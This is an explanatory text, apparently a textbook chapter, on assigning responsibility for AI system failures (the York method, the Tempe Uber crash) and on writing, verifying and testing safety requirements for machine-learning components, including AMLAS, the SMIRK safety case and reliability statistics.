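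Engineers have long used guidewords to find hazards in industrial plants. For example, "too much" might suggest an oversupply of a chemical. The York list for tasks includes "insufficient", "missing", "late", "incorrect", "conflict", "misassigned" and "overloaded". For each plausible failure, the team considers the effect on safety and changes the labels on the diagram. The team might relabel a person's task as causal responsibility, answerability or liability, but it can relabel an AI system's task only as causal responsibility. If the failure reveals a missing safeguard, the team adds a task and assigns it to someone.

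The paper's example is a car in which an AI system warns of pedestrians and a safety driver intervenes. If the warning is late and the car hits a pedestrian, the AI system is a cause of the collision. The driver is answerable for reacting too late, and perhaps liable, even though the late warning left little time. The driver therefore risks becoming a *liability sink*, someone who absorbs blame for errors they had no power to prevent. The team can then extend the diagram to the people who designed the warning and ask how they could make it earlier.

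### Looking forward: a diabetes risk predictor

The York researchers applied the method to a tool they were developing for patients with type 2 diabetes. The tool uses recent test results to rate a patient's risk of developing a related condition, or of having a heart attack or similar event, within six months. The clinician sees a rating of "high" or "low" during the consultation, as a second opinion, and can disregard it. An incorrect rating could leave a high-risk patient without treatment or lead to unnecessary treatment for a low-risk one.

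The first diagram shows the planned tasks. Staff at many clinics maintain the patient records, software companies supply the tools, and the AI developer trains and tests the model. One regulator approves the safety assessment, and a national institute publishes the clinical guidelines that helped the developer define high and low risk. The clinician uses the tool and has a duty of care, and the patient answers questions about symptoms and general health.

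Ryan and colleagues found about 20 times as many records from patients with low levels of deprivation as from patients with high levels. About 15 percent of the data were missing for patients with high levels, compared with about 5 percent for those with low levels. The reasons are unclear, but may include poorer access to health care and differences in how clinics test patients and report results. A model trained on these records could make more mistakes about deprived patients.

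Nobody had the task of preventing this. The clinics kept records to treat patients, and the developer reused them for training. Holding one clinician responsible for the gaps would also make little sense, because a single missed test hardly changes the dataset. Philosophers call this the problem of *insignificant hands*, in which many people together make a large difference even though each person makes almost none.

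The authors therefore add a task, "compensation for bias", and assign it to the AI developer, which has the skills to estimate missing values. If the predictor still performs worse for deprived patients, the developer is answerable, but can reply that it reduced the bias as far as possible and disclosed what remained. The clinician is still answerable for a wrong treatment decision and may be liable for it, but now has a reason to question the tool's ratings of deprived patients.

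Estimating missing values helps more with incomplete records than with patients who rarely visit a clinic, because the developer can learn little about those patients from the records it has. Only the clinics can collect that information. Ryan and colleagues suggest that asking clinicians about their record-keeping might lead to better data, but they assign their new task to the developer.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan and colleagues apply the guidewords more widely. The table summarises some of the results.

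| Possible failure | Added safeguard | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Software tools contain bugs that affect the predictions | Assess the quality of the tools | Still to be assigned |
| Training records are unbalanced or incomplete | Check the data and compensate where possible | AI developer |
| A prediction is wrong, or conflicts with the clinician's view | Use the tool's explanations, follow up patients, give priority to clinical expertise | Mainly the clinician |
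| An explanation adds little insight | Talk to the patient, give priority to clinical expertise | Clinician |

Much of the extra work falls on the clinician. According to the paper, this could lengthen consultations and overload clinicians, so that a tool meant to help them would increase the risk they carry. This may be the most useful finding in the example, because a RACI chart could show that the clinician had several new tasks, but not that most of them made up for failures that began elsewhere.

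The 2024 diagram also shows no owner for one task, developing good practice for medical AI, because there was little established guidance. In the later version, the authors assume that the health regulator has this task. A diagram makes such a gap easy to see, but naming the regulator in it does not mean that the regulator has agreed to do the work.

### Looking back: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (Uber ATG) had fitted with its own driving system, and a safety driver was at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data and video. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental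 Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the following sequence:

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle. The car is travelling at 44 mph. |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification changes repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause, without braking for it or alerting the driver. |
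| 0.2 | The pause ends, a warning sounds, and the system plans a gradual slowdown. |
| 0.02 | The driver starts to steer. The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. |

The system reported no faults. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using its record of her earlier positions, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber ATG had added the one-second pause to prevent sudden manoeuvres after false alarms. By the time the pause ended, avoiding the collision would have required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. In that situation, the system was designed to slow the car gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

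The driver was looking down for about five of the last six seconds, and phone records show her account was streaming a television programme. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber ATG's poor risk assessment and supervision of drivers, its lack of measures against *automation complacency* (paying less attention because a machine usually works), Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

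According to the report, Uber ATG had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations also had those duties. No document set out which departments and staff were responsible for assessing risk. Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events. Uber ATG then gave both tasks to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the video, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings before the crash.

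Uber ATG trained its drivers to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, so it knew about the hazard but left it largely to the driver. It also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

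Ryan and colleagues drew one diagram of the tasks before the crash and another of what went wrong. The table combines their main findings from both versions of the work.

| Task | Who had it | What went wrong | Resulting responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn of a collision | Driving system | Late | Causal only |
| Watch the road and intervene | Safety driver | Insufficient and late | Answerable, criminally liable |
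| Analyse the risks of testing | Uber ATG | Insufficient | Answerable, civil liability untested |
| Monitor the driver's attention | Uber ATG | Insufficient | Causal, civil liability untested |
| Maintain a safety culture | Uber ATG | Insufficient | Answerable, civil liability untested |
| Oversee testing | Regulators and lawmakers | Insufficient | Causal, no liability |

The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber ATG was not criminally liable, and the company settled the family's civil claim out of court. Ryan and colleagues regard the settlement as a missed opportunity to test who is liable for such accidents. The NTSB's findings do not determine liability either, because the agency does not assign blame and US law bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Its "probable cause" describes causal responsibility, though a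 reader could easily mistake it for a verdict on the driver.

The warning labelled with the guideword "late" came 0.2 seconds before impact because the system followed its design, so the important question is who approved that design. The York diagram links the late warning to Uber ATG's insufficient risk analysis, which had not produced adequate safety requirements for the driving system.

After the crash, Uber ATG created a separate safety department, put a second person back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. It also installed a system that alerts both driver and supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. An analysis done before the crash could in principle have led to the same changes, since each one assigns a missing task or restores a safeguard the company had removed.

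### Responsibility gaps and many hands

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. As *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) summarises the argument, nobody can predict the behaviour of a learning machine even in principle, so in some situations no human can be responsible for it. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), society must then either ban the machine or accept the gap. Porter and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they could have acted differently and foreseen the consequences. A gap could therefore arise because the developer of a learned model may not be able to foresee a particular error, and the operator may not be able to stop it.

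The *problem of many hands*, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson described in 1980, arises when so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say which of them is responsible. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) distinguishes this problem from a responsibility gap, in which no participant is *counterfactually* responsible, meaning roughly that none of them could have prevented the outcome.

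By that test, there was probably no responsibility gap in Tempe. The driver could have watched the road, and Uber ATG could have kept a second person in the car. But the company did have a problem of many hands internally. Accident reports do not name the individuals who made the decisions, so the York diagrams show Uber ATG as a single actor. Thompson's remedies include creating separate oversight bodies and giving conflicting responsibilities to different parties. Uber ATG had done the opposite by making its head of operations responsible for safety as well.

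The diabetes records are closer to a true gap, though of a particular kind. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) distinguishes four:

- In a *culpability gap*, nobody can fairly be blamed for the harm.
- In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain a decision to others.
- In a *public accountability gap*, citizens get no explanation from public bodies.
- In an *active responsibility gap*, nobody is aware, capable or motivated enough to prevent the harm in the first place.

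The missing data created an active responsibility gap, and the York authors narrowed it by giving the developer a new task.

Philosophers disagree about how much responsibility gaps matter. Some think they cannot be closed, while others think existing institutions can cope with them. Munch, Mainz and Bjerring argued in 2023 that a gap can be a good thing. According to Ryan and colleagues, their argument is that a gap spares individuals from unfair blame and that handing a decision to a machine can relieve people of a burden. Ryan and colleagues reply that developers should still try to clarify gaps and reduce them where possible, in order to learn from mistakes and keep people out of positions where they could be unfairly blamed, not to punish anyone.

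The two sides may be closer than this exchange suggests. Ryan and colleagues accept that some risk always remains and that it may be unfair to blame a developer who took every reasonable step to reduce it, so they can accept some culpability gaps. The other side's case for tolerating gaps is mostly about blame after the event, and gives little reason to leave a preventive task unassigned.

### How well the method has been tested

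Experts have reacted favourably to the York method, but nobody has yet reported a formal study with safety engineers in industry or a trial on a real safety case. The two examples are weak evidence that it can find unknown problems, because the Tempe diagrams rely on a completed accident investigation, and the authors were developing the diabetes predictor and had already identified problems with its training data. They suggest checking their diabetes diagrams against a real incident if one occurs.

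The labels also depend on judgement. In the 2024 version, the authors gave Uber ATG only causal responsibility for its poor risk analysis, because pressure to deliver meant the failure was possibly not voluntary. In the later version, they held the company answerable for the analysis and treated the pressure as a justification that individual employees might offer, although the facts of the crash had not changed. They have not yet developed criteria for choosing between these labels, so two teams could draw different diagrams of the same accident.

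The method also doesn't measure how much each failure contributes to the risk. Ryan and colleagues say that they cannot establish a definite causal link between flaws in the training data and poor predictions, because the model's workings are opaque. A completed "compensation for bias" task is therefore evidence that the developer was diligent. To find out whether the predictor is safe enough for deprived patients, the developer has to state how well it must perform for them and test it against that requirement.

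## Writing safety requirements and verifying the model against them

A limit on how many high-risk patients the diabetes predictor may miss must come from a hazard of the whole system, here a patient going untreated. It must also apply to something engineers can measure in the model's output. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, links system hazards to measurable model outputs in six stages. It first appeared as guidance in 2021, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version.

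### From a missed stop sign to a number

One example is a car that has to obey stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. Engineers first decide how many signs the car may miss in 1,000 miles, for instance by comparing it with a careful and competent human driver. They divide that number by the number of stop signs the car will meet in that distance to get the acceptable probability of missing one sign. The camera takes many frames as the car approaches, so the car can still stop if the detector fails in some of them. How many failures are acceptable depends on the frame rate and on how the decision software combines the results. The car's top speed and its braking distance on a bad road determine how early it must detect the sign.

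For this car, the analysis leads to three requirements on the detector:

- It must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95 percent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- It must report a stop sign that does not exist in fewer than 1 percent of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

A supplier could not derive these figures alone, because they depend on the brakes, the decision software and the roads. If the wording lets a tester pool the frames from all signs, a detector can pass even if it never detects one sign in twenty, provided it detects the other nineteen in every frame. A limit on consecutive misses would prevent this.

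Machine-learning engineers then need a limit they can check with test data. Paterson and colleagues choose a *mean average precision* of at least 0.90. This score, between 0 and 1, combines the share of signs the detector finds, the share of its detections that are real, and how well its outlines fit. No formula turns the three requirements into 0.90, so the developer has to show that a detector with this score meets all of them. The detector must also maintain this score across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, daylight, obstruction and damage to the sign. In the example, these levels make 1,728 combinations, not counting different types of sign.

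### The six stages

AMLAS assigns tasks to developers, safety engineers and domain experts. The table shows where their information would usually come from when three organisations are involved.

| Stage | Developer produces | Integrator supplies | User organisation supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component | System hazards, safety requirements and architecture | Where the system will work and who checks its output |
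| 2. Requirements | Measurable limits on errors, and the conditions in which they apply | How many errors the rest of the system can absorb | Which errors do most harm, how far conditions vary |
| 3. Data | Data requirements, three datasets, a log of how it made them | Type and position of sensors | Local equipment and population, expert labels |
| 4. Learning | The model, a log of design choices, internal test results | Limits on computing power | Acceptable balance between misses and false alarms |
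| 5. Verification | Independent test results or proofs | A realistic test platform | Conditions known to cause trouble |
| 6. Deployment | A list of assumptions, results of tests in the complete system | Final hardware and software | Changes in equipment, staff or surroundings |

*Scoping* is the stage that depends most on other parties. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* gives the example of a cancer screening tool, whose requirements depend on whether a clinician checks each result independently. Paterson and colleagues report that the first two stages were a significant challenge when a team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, the experimental sepsis system. Clinicians, safety engineers and machine-learning developers had to work out together which treatments were unsafe and how the model could contribute to them.

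In the *requirements* stage, the team also has to distinguish between errors by how dangerous they are. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph is less dangerous than reading it as 70 mph, but an accuracy score counts both errors equally. The team can check its requirements by asking domain experts to review them, or by simulating a system that meets them and watching what happens.

In the *data* stage, the developer specifies that the data must match the place of use (relevance), cover its conditions (completeness), include enough of each important group (balance) and have correct labels (accuracy). In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developer must remove images of signs that British roads do not have. Labels can matter as much as images. The AMLAS guidance cites an eye-disease model whose errors fell by 30 percent when three specialists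 settled their disagreements about labels by discussion instead of majority vote.

The developer divides the data into development data, internal test data and verification data, and keeps the verification data away from the people who build the model. During *learning*, several candidate models may meet every requirement, some with fewer misses and others with fewer false alarms. Choosing between them is a safety decision, so the developer should record the reason for the choice in its log.

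For verification, a separate team collects difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog at dusk. These cases are more common in the verification data than on the road, so estimating how often the model will fail in use takes further work beyond measuring its error rate on this data.

In *deployment*, the developer repeats the tests on the final hardware, as in EASA's process. The car's small computer, for example, may need a version of the model that stores its parameters less precisely. The tests also need repeating after updates. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that an application built on another company's language model may change in ways its owner doesn't control, so the owner cannot freeze the version it tested.

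AMLAS covers only the learned component, and mainly models trained on labelled examples. It assumes that the system-level safety requirements are correct. Paterson and colleagues leave open how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

### SMIRK, a complete safety case

Developers rarely publish their safety cases. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2023) presents a complete one for the learned component of SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. A group of Swedish companies and researchers built SMIRK, followed the 2021 version of AMLAS without its inventors' involvement, and released the code, the data and the 34 items of evidence that the method requires.

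SMIRK's radar tracks objects ahead. When it predicts a collision within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly check, compares the detected object with the training data. SMIRK ignores the detection if the object differs too much from that data. Otherwise, if the detection also passes a few plausibility rules, the car brakes at full power.

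The operating domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is very likely to be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something else ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The system requirement is therefore to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

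The team then set numerical limits for the detector. Most of them apply within a range of 80 metres, which fits the roughly 78 metres a car travels in four seconds at 70 km/h. But the main figure, 93 percent detection, comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The team used a feasibility study and system tests to check that this figure was workable, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents.

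Twenty data requirements follow. For example, the images must show pedestrians from every angle and at distances of 10 to 100 metres, and the outlines must be at most 10 percent larger than necessary. The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios. It also ran five plain shapes, such as cones and cylinders, as objects for which the car should not brake. Three adult figures went into the development data. The verification data contained three others: a businesswoman, a boy and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not worked on the model carried out the verification, with these results:

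| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the anomaly check, the detector exceeded the limit on false positives. The team had tuned it to meet that limit on development data in which the only non-human object was a cylinder, and it then classified pyramids as people. The anomaly check rejected every pyramid but also rejected some pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose from 165 to 2,927.

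The last row does not support Borg and colleagues' conclusion that SMIRK meets all its requirements. The written requirement allows two or more misses in up to 1 percent of sequences, but the test report uses a limit of 3 percent. With the anomaly check on, SMIRK meets only the 3 percent limit.

The team also reported results for subgroups that it had chosen for technical or ethical reasons. The percentages below are shares of pedestrian images at all distances unless stated. (The table above divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian, so its figures differ slightly.)

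| Subgroup | Pedestrian images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 202,712 | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Within 50 m | 86,856 | 0.2% | 3.4% |
| Running | 56,846 | 1.3% | 3.3% |
| Walking or standing | 145,866 | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the picture | 1,031 | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Woman | 67,569 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Man (construction worker) | 67,609 | 0.1% | 3.8% |
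| Child | 67,534 | 6.1% | 6.4% |

Of the 4,329 misses with the anomaly check on, 4,035 were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements, so the high figure for children is less alarming than it looks. Pedestrians at the edge of the picture are a more serious problem. The detector alone missed 165 of them, the same number it missed within 50 metres, so these were probably the same images. Someone stepping into view just ahead of the car would also be close and at the edge of the picture.

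Finally, the team tested the complete system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with shapes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the shapes, and it prevented a collision in 23 of the 25 pedestrian scenarios.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their safety case. They have not analysed how it would carry over to a real vehicle. Almost nothing in the simulated scenery varies except the clouds, so the detector has encountered very few things that are not pedestrians. All pedestrians share one radar signature and all shapes another, and more realistic signatures might have changed the system results. The anomaly check is unreliable at close range, so the team switched it off below 10 metres. The case also does not cover deliberate attacks or other driver-assistance systems in the same car.

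The companies were very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability. The published case therefore largely conceals which partner did what, and a disclaimer makes users responsible for all risks. A real product's safety case would need to show who had done each task.

### Tests, disturbances and proofs

SMIRK's verification relied on *held-out tests*, which use data not used in training. They work for a model of any size because the tester needs only its outputs. They show how often the model fails on inputs like those in the test set and, with enough examples, how often it fails on each subgroup. They provide little evidence about kinds of input that nobody collected.

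*Robustness tests* change the inputs and measure the effect. A tester can rotate an X-ray by a few degrees, blur a photograph or add artificial fog. In the stop-sign example, the tester increases the fog until the detector's score falls below 0.90, then compares that level with the fog expected where the car will drive. The user organisation or a domain expert has to supply the expected level. A tester can also use an optimisation program to search for the small change that worsens the model's performance most. This is a harder test than random noise, but a failed search does not prove that no harmful change exists. An annual competition for verification tools includes networks with built-in weaknesses that such searches tend to miss.

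A *formal proof* covers every input within a stated range, including those nobody has tried. A common property is that no small change to an image alters the model's answer:

$$\forall x:\ \lVert x-x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon \ \Rightarrow\ \arg\max_k f_k(x)=\arg\max_k f_k(x_0)$$

Here *x₀* is the original image, *ε* is the largest change allowed to any pixel value, and *fₖ* is the model's score for answer *k*. Many tools start with the range of possible inputs and calculate the range of values that each network layer can produce. If the lowest possible score for the right answer is above the highest possible score for every other answer, the property holds. The calculated ranges are usually wider than the true ones, so the tool may be unable to decide. It can then split the problem into smaller parts and try again until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time.

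The competition shows what size of network researchers are attempting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report 8 teams and 25 sets of problems. The following year's competition had 30 sets, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe. Some of them were:

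| Network | Parameters | Input values |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 |
| Recognition of small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| Recognition of larger photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 |

These are the sizes of the problems set, and a tool may fail to solve a problem in the time allowed. The properties to be proved also get weaker as the networks grow. For VGG16, some problems allow only a single pixel to change. The vision-transformer problems use networks that had to be shrunk to two or three layers, and these classify only about 60 percent of undisturbed images correctly. Paterson and colleagues conclude that proof methods do not yet scale to many of the networks industry uses. SMIRK's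 detector has fewer parameters than VGG16, but its images have more than 360,000 pixels, and the SMIRK team relied on tests alone.

Proofs are most useful for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning. The five inputs to ACAS Xu describe the aircraft's situation, so engineers can prove that it gives consistent advice throughout a region of the sky. When the input is a camera image, a proof about pixel values reveals little about how the network behaves in rain. Researchers can instead place an image generator in front of the network and prove a property over the generator's few inputs, such as distance and viewing angle. The result then depends on how realistic the generated images are.

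The proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one in the product. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, which can change the answer when two scores are almost equal. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules in 2026 because rounding tolerances meant that one tool could prove a property and another could "disprove" it.

### How a passed test can mislead

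*A model can meet a requirement on average and still fail for one group of people.* With the anomaly check on, SMIRK stayed well below its 7 percent limit on misses within 50 metres. But all 2,762 misses that the check added were within that distance, and 2,546 of them were of the construction worker. Each pedestrian figure ran through the same scenarios, so the worker should account for about a third of the pedestrian images at that range, or roughly 29,000. On that assumption, SMIRK missed the worker in about 9 percent of them, possibly because nobody in the training data wore work clothes. SMIRK braked in all four system tests with the worker, but four tests are too few to show that it detects the worker reliably. This matters because road workers are among the pedestrians a car is most likely to meet.

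The subgroup table shows this, but the safety case set no separate limit for any subgroup, so it did not count as a failure. A developer can prevent this by setting limits for important groups before testing and repeating the subgroup tests whenever it adds a safeguard. The developer cannot test every combination. The AMLAS guidance counts 16,856 combinations for a traffic-sign reader with 43 signs and only three varying conditions. A user organisation can help by naming the groups that matter locally and asking for their results, including the number of examples behind each result.

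Test data can leak into training, and a model may then do well because it was trained on the test cases. Neighbouring frames from one video are almost identical, so a random split would put near-copies on both sides of the split. SMIRK's developers kept each video together when they divided the development data, and used different human figures in each of the three main datasets. But four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios in the system tests used a figure from the training data. Test data can also leak through developers. If they see which verification cases failed, they can fix those cases without fixing the general weakness, and the data can no longer serve as an independent test.

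A reviewer can look for leaks by checking whether the same person, place or recording appears in more than one dataset, and by reading the log of who had access to the verification data. A sharp fall in performance on new data from another source may also indicate a leak, although a real difference between the sources could cause it too.

The requirement itself can be wrong. In one SMIRK test, a pedestrian starts 20 metres away and runs towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car passes because it starts braking, which is all the test requires, but it still hits the pedestrian at 15.99 metres per second. Verification cannot reveal this kind of fault because it only checks the model against the requirement.

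The developer can find some of these faults by tracing every number back to a hazard and asking who chose it and why. That would have exposed SMIRK's borrowed 93 percent and its two different limits for consecutive misses. It also helps to record the outcome of each test as well as the verdict, and the collision is visible in Borg and colleagues' results because they did so. Other faults appear only in use, as in a decision-support system for prostate cancer described by Paterson and colleagues, which could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of the diseased tissue on the image. The team had not listed this hazard during design and had to reopen its hazard analysis after clinicians began using the system. Validation addresses whether the requirements suit the people and the place.

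## Estimating how often the model will fail in use

A verification team collects hard cases on purpose, so a model's error rate on them is a poor guide to how often it will fail in use. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, distinguishes debug testing, which looks for failures so that engineers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which runs the system as it would be used in service to estimate how often it will fail there. Fixing many faults found in debug testing may barely lower the failure rate in service. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

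How often a fault appears depends on the operational profile, which the user organisation largely decides. The developer can therefore guarantee a failure rate only if the user organisation keeps to a stated profile.

### The same detector at two sites

Take an invented example, an obstacle detector for driverless trucks in freight yards. It misses 1 obstacle in 10,000 by day and 1 in 100 at night. Its overall failure rate is an average, weighted by the profile:

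$$p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

Here *wᵢ* is the share of obstacles that the truck meets in condition *i*, and *pᵢ* is the failure rate in that condition.

| | Yard working mostly by day | Yard with a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Share of obstacles met at night | 5% | 40% |
| Day misses | 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000095 | 0.60 × 0.0001 = 0.00006 |
| Night misses | 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005 | 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004 |
| Overall failure rate | about 0.0006 | about 0.004 |
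| Average time between misses, at 100 obstacles a day | 17 days | 2.5 days |

If the developer claims a failure rate of at most 0.001, the claim is true at the first yard and wrong by a factor of four at the second, even though the model is the same. Both yards may be inside the operating domain if the domain lists only the permitted conditions. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, a 2025 paper, treats a careful description of the input frequencies as a key requirement when engineers define the domain. Such a description would show the difference between the two yards.

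Solving the equation for the night share shows that the claim holds as long as the truck meets no more than about 9 percent of its obstacles at night. That limit is a condition of use that only the yard can keep to. The developer could also give customers the day and night rates separately, so each yard can calculate its own overall rate. The yard then needs to know what share of its obstacles the truck meets at night, which may differ a lot from the share of hours the truck works at night.

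### How many trials without a failure

To estimate these rates, the developer has to run trials. Suppose each trial fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability of *n* successes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The tester wants *n* to be large enough that a model with a failure rate of *p* or worse would pass with a probability of at most 1 − *C*, where *C* is the confidence level:

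$$(1-p)^n \le 1-C \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

The inequality changes direction because ln(1 − *p*) is negative. For *p* = 0.001 and *C* = 0.95, the right-hand side is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or about 2,994.2, so the tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure. At 95 percent confidence, 3/*p* is a good approximation of the number of trials needed.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
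|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

The 95 percent confidence level means that a model whose true miss rate is above the limit would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. It is not the probability that this model is good. A good model can also easily fail the test. The day yard's detector has a true miss rate of 0.0006, well under the limit, but would complete 2,995 trials without a miss only about 17 percent of the time. A tester who plans to allow one miss needs about 4,740 trials to make the same claim.

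The trials must also follow the profile of the place where the system will work. At the day yard's 5 percent, only about 150 of the 2,995 trials take place at night. If all 150 succeed, the tester can conclude by the same formula only that the night failure rate is below 2 percent. At the yard with the night shift, a 2 percent failure rate at night would make the overall rate at least 0.8 percent, so a perfect result at the first yard is nearly useless to the second. The tester can run extra night trials and then reduce their weight in the average. Zhao notes that this reweighting can give an unbiased estimate, but the tester has to know the profile to do it.

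Trials can easily fail to be independent. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 2,995 in about five minutes, and they may all show the same parked trailer. Zhao gives duplicates and groups of images from the same source as examples of this problem in image classification. Counting such images as separate trials makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. The formula also assumes that the tester recognises every failure and that nobody changes the model afterwards.

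### Where testing runs out

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing alone cannot show the very low failure rates that some industries require. A requirement often quoted for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the formula above, showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli use a similar requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculate that a single failure would take about 1.14 million years to appear with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

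One proposed way around the problem is to use a reliability growth model, which predicts how a program improves as engineers find and remove its bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to six experimental programs and found that the last bug engineers would need to remove would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. Another is to run several separately written versions and let them vote, but the reliability calculation then assumes that the versions fail independently. In experiments, versions failed together more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for every version.

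Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same limit by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from the assessor's prior belief and updates it with evidence. If a system has run for *t₀* hours without failure and the assessor knows nothing else about it, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failure is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). A thousand hours without failure therefore give even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failure. To have even odds for a billion hours, the assessor must either observe a billion hours without failure or already have strong reasons to trust the system.

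Such reasons are hard to find. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its earlier projects and we have no other information, the probability that it succeeds in the next one is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 90 percent after eight successes. That is far too low to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

Testing can support more modest targets, such as a failure rate of 0.001 per obstacle, which takes a few thousand trials. Littlewood and Strigini point out that in some work, such as surgery, people fail often enough that a moderately reliable machine could reduce the risk. A system that acts rarely is also easier to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing could show that it meets the aviation requirement.

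Kalra and Paddock conclude in *Driving to Safety* that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries in driverless cars. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each road death, and RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) estimates that a driverless car would need to be driven 275 million miles to show, with 95 percent confidence, that it does at least as well. Kalra and Paddock give a range from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on what the developer wants to show.

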